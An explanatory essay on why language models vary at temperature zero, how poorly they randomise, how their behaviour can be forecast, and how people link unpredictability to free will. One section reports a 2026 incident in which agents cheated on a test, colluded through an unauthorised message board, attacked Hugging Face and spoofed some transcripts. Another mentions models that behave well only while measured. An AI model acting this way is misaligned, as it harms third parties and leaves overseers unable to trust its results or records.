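At temperature zero there is no draw, so the same prompt ought to produce the same text every time. On most services it doesn't.

The trouble begins with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of any number. It adds 4 to 1,000 and rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. So

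(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010.

Real computers store numbers in binary, but they have the same problem. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps slightly less than three decimal digits.

Rounding would not make results differ if the computer always added the same numbers in the same order. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He argues that when a language model writes a reply, the order of addition does not depend on the unpredictable order in which a graphics chip's many cores finish their shares of the work. Many engineers had believed that it did, but repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gives exactly the same result each time.

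Servers save time by processing many users' requests in one batch, and the number of requests in the batch changes the order of the additions. In a large batch, each core can do all the additions for one request. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the program splits a single request's additions among several cores and then combines their totals. In the three-digit example, a core that adds all three numbers from left to right gets 1,000. If one core takes the 1,000 and another adds the two 4s, the combined total is 1,010.

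Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. The new routines were slower in a test with a smaller model, where 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary routines, 55 with the first version of the new ones, and 42 after the lab improved one of them.

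The ordinary system's predictability depended on the level of detail. The most common text appeared only 78 times, so a forecaster who always predicted it would have been right less than 8 per cent of the time. But a forecaster predicting only the city given as Feynman's birthplace could have relied on New York, because Queens is part of it.

### How a rounding error spreads

A tiny error can change a token only when two scores are almost equal. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run of the same prompt, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. From that token on, the two runs continued different texts. This is more likely to happen with reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, because longer outputs contain more near-ties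 and leave more text in which the runs can differ.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. One reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was tested on a mathematics competition called AIME. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. AIME has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On another mathematics test, with 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. When Yuan and colleagues did the calculations in a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven digits, the variation on AIME disappeared.

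They attributed the changing order of addition to how a chip schedules its work, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes that passage as an example of the mistaken explanation. Their measurements are valid whether or not that explanation is right, since they varied the batch size and the chips directly.

Engineers can now make replies repeatable, within limits. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, has adopted the lab's routines. SGLang also accepts a separate seed for each request, so that replies repeat even above temperature zero. The program runs about 34 per cent slower in this deterministic mode, which LMSYS recommends mainly for debugging and reproducing results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that such routines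 still give different results on different chip designs, and describes work on a faster way to make those results agree.

Customers of a commercial service have less control. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of fixed-seed requests to OpenAI's models. The replies still sometimes diverged, though only at a small number of token positions.

### Text that the user does not see

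What a user types is often a small part of what the model reads. Hydari and Iqbal list other parts that can change between requests, including the operator's instructions, stored memories, documents the system has looked up, and the list of available tools. The company may also replace the model with a newer version. A customer who asks the refund agent the same question on Monday and on Friday may get different answers because the shop changed its rules on Wednesday.

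Even a very short piece of hidden text can change a model's answer. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for a random whole number from 1 to 30. When a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, generated its whole reply, its most likely answer was 12, with a probability of 0.81. When Ansari started the reply with the word "Answer:", the most likely answer became 15, with a probability of 0.99. A user who saw only the question and the number would not know why the answer had changed.

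### Asked for a random number

Language models are bad at making random choices, even though they draw every token at random. Most researchers have tested this by asking a model for a number many times and counting the answers. Ansari instead calculated the exact probability of each number, which separates the model's bias toward certain numbers from the chance variation in the draws.

Ansari compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. All 15 spread their choices less evenly afterwards. Before tuning, Gemma-3-4B picked 17 with a probability slightly below one in thirty, the probability under an even choice. After tuning, again with the start of its reply supplied, it picked 17 with a probability above 0.999. Its choice then had less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty, compared with 4.9 bits for an even choice among thirty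 numbers. The tuned models had different favourites, but they almost never picked 1 or the highest number allowed, and they avoided multiples of ten.

Language models are also poor at simulating coin tosses. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked seven models to toss a fair coin 50 times, each in a separate request. GPT 5.1 answered "heads" 84 per cent of the time in English but 54 per cent in Chinese, which is well within what a fair coin could produce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered "tails" in English and leaned towards "heads" in French.

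Raising the temperature does not always make a model's answers more varied. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a probability of 49 per cent and "0" otherwise, and they answered "0" almost every time. Setting one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to its maximum temperature of 2 made essentially no difference. One possible reason follows from the softmax formula. If one token's score is 10 points above another's, the odds in its favour are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, at a temperature of 1, and still e⁵, or about 148 to 1, at a temperature of 2. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that a model that reasons before it answers may also have settled on a choice in its reasoning, which leaves little to chance in the final draw.

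Gu and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit the bias. They told a model to guard four servers by inspecting one at a time, each with equal probability, against an attacker who learns its pattern of inspections. If the model did this, the attacker would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Against three Gemini models, an attacker who always chose the least-inspected server would have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of the time. The models could still apply the idea of an even spread. When Gu and colleagues supplied a random number, strong models could convert it into a correct random choice, and Yang and Zhang found that models asked to write a program for the task wrote one that worked.

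Harder tests give similar results. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) contains 448 tasks, such as giving a possible number of faulty parts in a batch. Each model answered each question 100 times. It failed a task only if its answers matched the expected distribution so poorly that a true random source would do as badly less than once in 10,000 attempts. Every model passed fewer than 40 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed about 15 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5 per cent, both fewer than a much smaller open model.

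People have favourites too. Ansari cites studies in which 28 per cent of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a digit. But each person answered only once, whereas researchers ask the same model the same question repeatedly, and it has no memory of its earlier answers. This makes the model's trials closer than the human studies to the replays that God arranges for Alice.

It is fairer to compare models with people over a series of choices, because a model can then see its earlier picks, as a person can remember theirs. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports that the best of 11 models reproduced 40 per cent of the required distributions when it gave many numbers in one reply. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 reproduced none. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when shown all its previous picks, spread its choices fairly evenly but tended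 to move away from the latest one. People make the same mistake when they invent a series of coin tosses and switch between heads and tails too often.

A model's statement that it chose at random is poor evidence that it did. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined answers in which two models claimed to have picked randomly between two options in tests of social bias. Random choices would have favoured the same target about half the time, but the models did so in 65 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the test.

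### What the "non-determinism" amounts to

| Source of variation | What settles the outcome | What the user is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The draw | The probabilities and the seed | A number that someone could record, though chance may have helped to produce it |
| Rounding | The size of the batch and the type of chip | A circumstance unrelated to the question |
| Unseen text or a new model | Decisions by the operator, and earlier conversations | A circumstance that may be a good reason for a different answer |

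Thinking Machines Lab notes that the server itself is deterministic, although engineers call these systems non-deterministic. Given exactly the same requests in the same batches, it would do the same calculations and return the same text. Its inputs include other people's requests, which a single user cannot see, so she may mistake their effects on her answers for randomness.

Some researchers think that engineers should not try to remove the variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) calls variability "the heartbeat" of artificial cognition in its full title. A user can learn from the range of answers a model might give, since one reply may hide that another was almost as likely. But fixing the seed does not take that range away, because someone who runs a prompt with 1,000 recorded seeds sees the same variety as before and can also repeat any reply she wants to examine.

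Suppose the refund agent's scores for paying and refusing are almost equal. It pays one customer at noon, when the server is busy, and refuses another with the same evidence at midnight. Better routines would make the two decisions match, but if the agent then refused both customers, its reasons for refusing would be no better than they were at midnight. Its goals and its way of weighing evidence would be the same, and these are what matter in the accounts of Frankfurt, Fischer and Ravizza, and List. A libertarian would also see no loss of free will, because the difference came from other people's requests and not from an undetermined choice by the agent. The change would affect the agent's free will only if free will were defined as requiring unpredictability.

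## How well a language model's behaviour can be forecast

Anyone with a copy of a language model can find out its reply to a given prompt by running it. But a shop that uses a model to decide refunds can't run it on emails that customers haven't written yet. The shop can forecast those decisions only if similar emails lead to similar decisions.

### Changes of wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, showed how badly forecasts of a language model's behaviour could fail with the models of the time. They changed only the layout of each task, such as the capital letters in a label or the punctuation after it. For each of 53 tasks, they tested ten random layouts and measured the gap in a model's accuracy between the best and the worst. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with Meta's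 LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and instruction tuning.

Sclar and colleagues could not recommend a good prompt layout, because a layout that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. When either the 13B or the 70B version of LLaMA-2 beat the other by at least two points, switching to a different layout made the other version win by at least two points about 14 per cent of the time.

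A model adapts when it responds to a relevant difference. A customer service model that handles refunds adapts if it pays a woman whose lamp arrived broken and refuses a man who broke his own. If it pays her when she writes "Order number: 512" but refuses when she writes "ORDER NUMBER 512", its behaviour varies without serving any goal.

Conditional entropy can measure how much the layout matters. Let A be the agent's decision, C the evidence and W the layout. The effect of the layout is

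H(A|C) − H(A|C, W),

the uncertainty that disappears when someone who knows the evidence also learns the layout. Suppose two layouts are equally common, and the agent always pays with one and always refuses with the other. The effect is then 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Someone who knows the layout can predict this agent perfectly, but it is no more flexible than a neighbour who takes her umbrella whenever the newspaper prints the forecast in capitals. For an agent that ignores layout, the effect is zero.

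Recent models still react to irrelevant changes. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the character that separates examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. According to *Brittlebench* (2026), the most capable models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the questions contained typing errors. The tests differ too much for the gap between this figure and 76 points to show a trend.

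Part of the measured sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They found that common marking methods often reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, and concluded that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed. Their criticism also applies to the 2023 results from Sclar and colleagues, who usually checked which permitted answer the model gave the highest probability. When they checked instead whether the reply began with the expected words, the gaps were even larger.

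A forecast of what an agent will tell a customer may only need to predict the meaning of the reply, since "refund approved" and "we'll return your money" tell her the same thing. But an agent's reply often goes to another program, where the exact words can matter. If the payment software recognises only the word "refund", the customer won't get her money when the agent uses the second phrase.

### Will it get this question right?

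*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argued that predicting what AI systems will do should be a field separate from safety and explainability, though related to them. One problem for this field is that developers usually publish average scores, while a user wants to know how a system will do on a single case.

Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly. Someone who knows only this has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether its next answer will be correct. She then learns which half of the questions are easy, and that the model gets all of the easy ones and 60 per cent of the hard ones right. Her best guess for every question is still "correct", and she will still be right 80 per cent of the time. But her average uncertainty has fallen to 0.49 bits, and she knows to check the answers to the hard questions.

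*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) extends this idea from two levels of difficulty to 18 scales. They cover abilities such as logical reasoning and spatial navigation, and knowledge of subjects such as natural science. According to *Scales++* (2025), the language model GPT-4o follows a written guide to rate how much each question demands on each scale, from 0 to 5. A model's results at different levels of demand give a profile of its abilities. A separate program then uses the demands of a new question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly, even if the question belongs to a kind of task that nobody has tried. It also accounts for how hard the answer is to guess, since random guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average.

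The method predicts whether an answer will be correct, but not what the model will write or which mistake it will make if it is wrong, much as chess ratings forecast the result of a game but not the moves. It also needs questions with agreed answers, so it is little help in predicting how an agent will treat a rude customer.

### Forecasting what has not happened yet

A developer might test a model on a thousand prompts before releasing it to people who send billions, so some behaviour will appear only after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate how likely such behaviour is from tests in which it never appeared.

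They estimate, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour. For most prompts p is tiny, so the risk depends mainly on how fast the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. At the top end the points lie roughly on a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

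For example, suppose that the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 would have a probability of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on prompts that asked Claude models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, and 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72 per cent. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve for the scores.

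They also gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions, such as telling it to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were wrong by 0.05 on average. They warned that a model's choices on such questions may not match its behaviour in more open situations.

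A behaviour can be almost certain to occur somewhere even if it is very unlikely on every single occasion. If n prompts have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one bad reply is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of causing trouble, the chance that at least one does is about 63 per cent. Nobody can predict which prompt it will be. Similarly, an insurer can forecast how many houses in a city will burn down but not which ones.

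These forecasts assume that the prompts after release resemble those in the test. People who attack language models adapt to what they find, so their prompts may come to differ from the test prompts, and the forecasts could then be of little use.

### Can a model forecast itself?

Lloyd proved that no decider can always work out its own decisions faster than it makes them, but a decider might still foresee many of them. Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) tested how many of its own decisions a language model can foresee. They asked a model, for example, what the second letter of its reply to a certain prompt would be, or whether the reply would be an even number. The model had to answer at once, so that it couldn't write out the reply first and read the answer off it.

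Without special training, models forecast their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. This improvement could have come from the examples alone, so the researchers trained a different model on the same examples and asked it to make the same forecasts.

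| Model whose replies were forecast | Accuracy when it forecast itself | Accuracy when the other model forecast it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it forecast Llama's replies much less accurately than Llama itself did. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent.

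Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no examples of forecasts about its new behaviour, but its forecasts afterwards matched its new replies 35.4 per cent of the time and its old ones 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept describing its old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model partly works out its reply internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why it failed when the reply was long. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked how long a reply would be, or what they would call the main character of a story. They also had no special insight into whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", which users would care about far more than the second letter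 of a reply. Llama forecast this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, which had a record of Llama's past behaviour, forecast it about Llama with 76.5 per cent.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports a negative result, and suggests that a model may predict itself better than another model can without introspecting. Two models that learned from different data, or that learn in different ways, may find different patterns easy to learn. Llama's habits might then be easier for Llama to learn than for GPT-4o. A stricter test would compare a model with one that is nearly identical.

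Other experiments test for a different kind of self-knowledge. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a study by Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues, who report that language models can recognise random noise added to their internal activity. A model could do this without being able to predict its own reply, just as a person who notices that she is dizzy may not know what she will say next.

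Lloyd's private test asked deciders whether they could predict their own decisions. On this evidence, a language model can predict only some of its short decisions, and only after training. Without such training, a chatbot's account of what it would do in an emergency is therefore a poor forecast.

### Errors that repeat and errors that don't

Suppose two refund agents each wrongly refuse one deserving customer in ten. Agent A refuses everyone who writes in French and nobody else, while Agent B refuses customers at random. A forecaster who has studied both agents can predict exactly which customers Agent A will refuse, but not which ones Agent B will, even though their error rates are the same.

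Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind of error language models make. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into a part that stays the same each time, the *bias*, and a part that changes, the *variance*:

error = bias² + variance.

*Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, if every error repeats, to 1, if none does.

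Their coding tasks are the easiest to follow. A program that the model writes scores 1 on each test it passes and 0 on each test it fails. If it passes a test in a share q of the runs, the average squared error is 1 − q, which splits into

1 − q = (1 − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the variance, and dividing it by 1 − q leaves q, so the error-incoherence for a single test is the pass rate. Agent B has an error-incoherence of 0.9 because it pays each customer 90 per cent of the time. Agent A's is 0 because it refuses each French letter every time. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a related measure based on the probability given to each option.

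In the summer of 2025, researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models' errors were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

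Harder questions usually take longer, so difficulty might explain the result. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs had more incoherent errors than the shorter half, although both halves were about equally accurate. Allowing models to reason for longer had a much weaker effect and, if anything, slightly reduced incoherence.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest questions, though this second trend was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger of these models reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

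Incoherent errors can still be deterministic, and they need not be random. The small models ran at temperature zero, and the variance was measured across 4,096 starting points. For the science questions, Hägele and colleagues showed each model ten different sets of worked examples and drew three replies for each set. Some of the variance may therefore reflect the sensitivity to irrelevant context that Sclar and colleagues measured, and someone who knew which examples the model had seen might have predicted part of that variance.

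Averaging several attempts makes a model more consistent. If E attempts are independent, the variance of their average is 1/E that of a single attempt, and the bias stays the same. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this for o4-mini on science questions. The method would help Agent B but not Agent A, whose attempts all contain the same mistake. It is also hard to use for actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a customer.

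In a summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Objections to the measure

RobertM sharply criticised this conclusion in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*. He pointed out that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can be high even when both kinds of error are tiny. A very capable model might have a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and he saw no reason to feel safe from such a model. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. He also argued that the paper's abstract stressed the cases in which larger models were less coherent, although in most experiments their coherence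 stayed the same or improved.

One of the researchers conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They revised the summary to clarify this. Another reply defended the measure on the grounds that if a model's errors are mostly variance, any wrong goal it pursues will probably differ between runs.

That defence holds only for errors that show up in the tests. RobertM worried about a model that behaves well while people are measuring it and pursues its own aim later. The researcher answered that such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But it would count as biased only if the tests included a case where it acted on its aim.

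On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that fails more often gets a *lower* score. The result about longer tasks therefore doesn't follow simply from models making more mistakes on harder tasks, though a commenter thought it did. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* makes a better objection, which is that on many questions a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answers look plausible than a short one can. Longer runs would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model answered. If so, the length of the reasoning would still help to forecast inconsistent errors, but it would reveal less about the models.

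Another commenter noted that varying one's behaviour is sometimes the best strategy, as when a card player bluffs unpredictably. Such a player would score as incoherent on the measure however well he played. This matters little for science questions, which have one right answer, but a female house fly dodging a pursuer would do badly if her movements varied little.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, but Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board. Many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

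OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one, Ryan Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). One of them later published an account titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

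The investigators could still suggest why the agents had done it. Greenblatt reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the likely motive as finding out how the scoring program worked. The attack makes sense if we suppose that the agents wanted a high score and believed that understanding the scoring program would help them get one. Dennett's intentional stance therefore explained the attack afterwards, although it had not given anyone a forecast of it. Many other plans, including solving the problems honestly, would have served the same goal.

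The explanation also depends on records that the agents could influence. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the motive is a well-supported inference, not an established fact.

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues would have had difficulty here even with plenty of test data, because it assumes that the model will face the same kinds of prompt in use as in testing. Once the agents could exchange messages, each agent's output became part of the others' prompts.

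## Studies of when people see freedom in unpredictable behaviour

An observer who can't predict what something will do may suppose that it is choosing freely. In *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, the psychologists Ebert and Wegner (2011) tested whether people make this inference. Earlier surveys had found that most people, when asked in general terms, say free will could not exist in a fully deterministic world. People who believe this might take any sign that behaviour is not determined as a sign of freedom, even when the behaviour results from chance.

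### Pressing keys on command

In the first experiment, 249 people from Harvard's pool of volunteers saw the letter P or Q on a screen 100 times, and each time pressed the matching key. For some the letters alternated, and for the others the computer picked each letter at random. Afterwards they rated four statements from 1 to 5, including one that they had felt they were freely choosing the keys. After Ebert and Wegner excluded 35 careless or self-contradictory participants, the average rating was 3.81 for the random order and 3.41 for the alternating one.

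The participants pressed whatever key the screen told them to in both conditions, so those with the random order had no more choice than the rest. They felt freer anyway, though the difference was small. The order of the letters accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings. Another way to express the size of the effect is the chance that a person picked from the random group gave a higher rating than one picked from the alternating group. If the ratings in both groups follow bell curves with standard deviation s, and their averages differ by D, this chance is

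P = Φ(D / (s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Here D is 0.40 and s is about 0.95, so P is about 62 per cent. It would be 50 per cent if the order made no difference.

The random order was also harder to follow, so Ebert and Wegner showed half the participants a preview, such as "I'll press P", just before each letter. Without the preview, people took a median of 470 milliseconds to respond to the random order, against 372 for the alternating order. The preview removed this difference in speed, but people still felt freer with the random order. The effect did not depend on whether they believed in free will.

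The result is less clear because one of the four statements was that the key the participant pressed was the unavoidable product of prior events. In the alternating condition each letter followed from the one before, so participants who noticed the pattern had a good reason to agree, however free they felt. The statements about choosing freely and having no choice don't have this problem. Their averages were 3.71 against 3.25 without the preview and 3.30 against 2.99 with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, although each comparison used only about half the participants.

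### Wandering triangles

For the second experiment, 299 people watched videos of a small coloured triangle and imagined that it was an alien on another planet. The triangle moved in runs of nine actions, each made up of three steps forward, two left turns, two right turns and two rests. One kind of alien repeated the same run seven times. The other performed the nine actions in a newly shuffled order each time. There are

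9! / (3! × 2! × 2! × 2!) = 7,560

possible orders, so each new run carries about 12.9 bits of uncertainty for a viewer who knows what it contains. The repeating alien's later runs carry none for a viewer who remembers the first.

Viewers answered ten questions about how freely the alien chose, and gave the shuffling alien an average of 3.36 and the repeating one 2.76. The scale's midpoint was 3, so they leaned slightly towards seeing the shuffling alien as free and the repeating one as not free. They also judged the shuffling alien more thoughtful about what it did, but not significantly more alive, intelligent or competent.

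Ebert and Wegner then repeated the experiment with 103 other people. They told these participants that the aliens could travel only on flat ground, and a white path showed from the start every place that the alien would visit. The shuffling alien still scored higher, by 3.26 to 2.67. Because the ground shaped both aliens' behaviour equally, Ebert and Wegner concluded that viewers were mistaking randomness for freedom. But the path didn't show when the alien would turn or rest, and a viewer could reasonably suppose that the alien was deciding that. The first experiment is better evidence of a mistake, because its participants knew that the screen dictated every key.

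Viewers who saw the aliens on the path did not hold the shuffling one more responsible if it harmed somebody. The responsibility ratings were 3.03 and 3.00, compared with 3.24 and 2.82 without the path. The extra freedom people see in random behaviour may therefore not be the kind that justifies blame.

The experiments cannot show that people respond to indeterminism itself. A viewer sees only that the movements have no obvious pattern, and would have seen the same if the order had come from the digits of π, which follow a fixed rule. Ebert and Wegner accepted that a sufficiently complicated deterministic system should look free too. They cautioned that their results do not establish randomness as necessary or sufficient for an action to seem free, and said that the action must at least make sense in context.

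The experiment shows that people see more freedom in patternless movement than in mechanical repetition. But the experimenters gave the two aliens no visible goal, so that neither would look more purposeful than the other, and as a result neither adapted to anything. An alien that went round walls to reach food would have been easy to predict, yet viewers might have thought it freer than either of them.

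### Awkward gadgets and a robot's timing

People may credit unpredictable things with minds because doing so helps them make sense of what happens. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) tested this explanation. In five studies, people attributed more humanlike mental states to a nonhuman thing when it seemed less predictable, or when they had more to gain from mastering it. In a sixth, thinking of a thing as humanlike made it seem more predictable and easier to understand.

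*Are you looking at me*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, gives an example from Nicholas Epley, one of the researchers. A driver whose car starts gets on with his day, but if it doesn't start, he gets angry at it as though it had a mind. He is using something like Dennett's intentional stance because his usual way of predicting the car has failed. This may make him feel better informed, but it won't necessarily improve his predictions. He would probably deny that the car had chosen to stay in the garage. Waytz and colleagues note that such beliefs range from weak metaphors to firm convictions. Even someone firmly convinced that a thing has a mind need not believe that it has free will.

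Variation can also make a robot seem human. In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022), pairs of people did a button-pressing task, each beside a humanoid robot called iCub. Sometimes a program controlled the robot's button presses, and sometimes the other member of the pair did so from another room. According to IIT, the Italian research institute that reported on the work, the researchers made the program by slightly varying an average profile of human responses. Its reaction times fell within the human range but were not distributed the way a human's are.

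When a person controlled the robot, participants recognised this more often than chance. When the program controlled it, the robot passed the researchers' non-verbal version of the Turing test. Ciardo and colleagues suggest that people use the range of variation as a hint of humanness. The researchers did not ask about free will, and a robot can have human timing without any control over what it does. But the result suggests that a program could make a robot seem more human by varying its delays by the right amount, without changing any of its decisions.

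### Robots that people believe to be conscious

Other researchers kept an agent's behaviour the same and varied what they told people about its inner life. Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, asked 179 people to imagine machines that look, talk and act just like human beings. Some read that the machines feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate, while the others read that they do none of these things. One machine, Sal, notices that a man has left his wallet in a coffee shop, and either returns or steals it.

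Readers rated from 1 to 6 whether Sal had acted of his own free will. The average was 4.98 for the conscious Sal and 2.97 for the non-conscious Sal, and his honesty made no difference. The effect of consciousness is much larger than those of randomness. In an earlier experiment, Shepherd varied both consciousness and determinism in the same story. Both affected how free people thought the character was, but consciousness mattered more.

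The description of the unconscious Sal may have exaggerated the effect, because it said he does not consciously deliberate. Some readers may have taken this to mean he doesn't deliberate at all, and denied him free will for that reason. Sytsma and Snater (2021) raise a related doubt in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*. Philosophers often use "consciousness" for what experiences feel like, but Sytsma and Snater think the word ordinarily has to do with being awake, aware and in control. Someone who reads that a robot isn't conscious might therefore imagine it acting without awareness or control, like a sleepwalker.

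Nahmias, Allen and Loveall (2019), in *When Do Robots have Free Will?*, investigated which parts of consciousness matter. In their first study, students read about either people or robots who did the same things, such as hesitating in a shop between two boxes of cereal. The students credited the robots with much less free will, although they were told that the robots behaved just like people. It made no detectable difference whether the robots had learned from experience or had all their knowledge programmed in. This seems to count against the idea that people deny robots free will because programmers fixed their behaviour in advance. But Nahmias and colleagues point out that readers may picture every robot as pre-programmed, even after reading a short description to the contrary.

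In their second study, 278 students read that the robots either really felt pain, saw colours and experienced emotions, or only appeared to. They read nothing about deliberation. The students rated the conscious robots higher for free will, but only by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, a barely statistically significant difference. They did not rate the conscious robots significantly higher for moral responsibility.

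The effect may be smaller than Shepherd's because the description left out deliberation, but the questions also differed. Shepherd asked whether one machine had acted freely on one occasion, whereas Nahmias and colleagues combined the answers to eight questions about robots in general. The students they surveyed thought that the unconscious robots could reason and reflect about as well as the conscious ones, so these students, at least, were probably not picturing sleepwalkers.

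| Study | What differed | Average ratings of freedom | Chance that the higher-rated case wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebert and Wegner, keys | Random or alternating letters | 3.81 and 3.41 out of 5 | 62% |
| Ebert and Wegner, triangles | Shuffled or repeated movements | 3.36 and 2.76 out of 5 | 69% |
| Ebert and Wegner, triangles on a path | Shuffled or repeated movements | 3.26 and 2.67 out of 5 | 70% |
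| Shepherd | Conscious or unconscious machine | 4.98 and 2.97 out of 6 | 85% |
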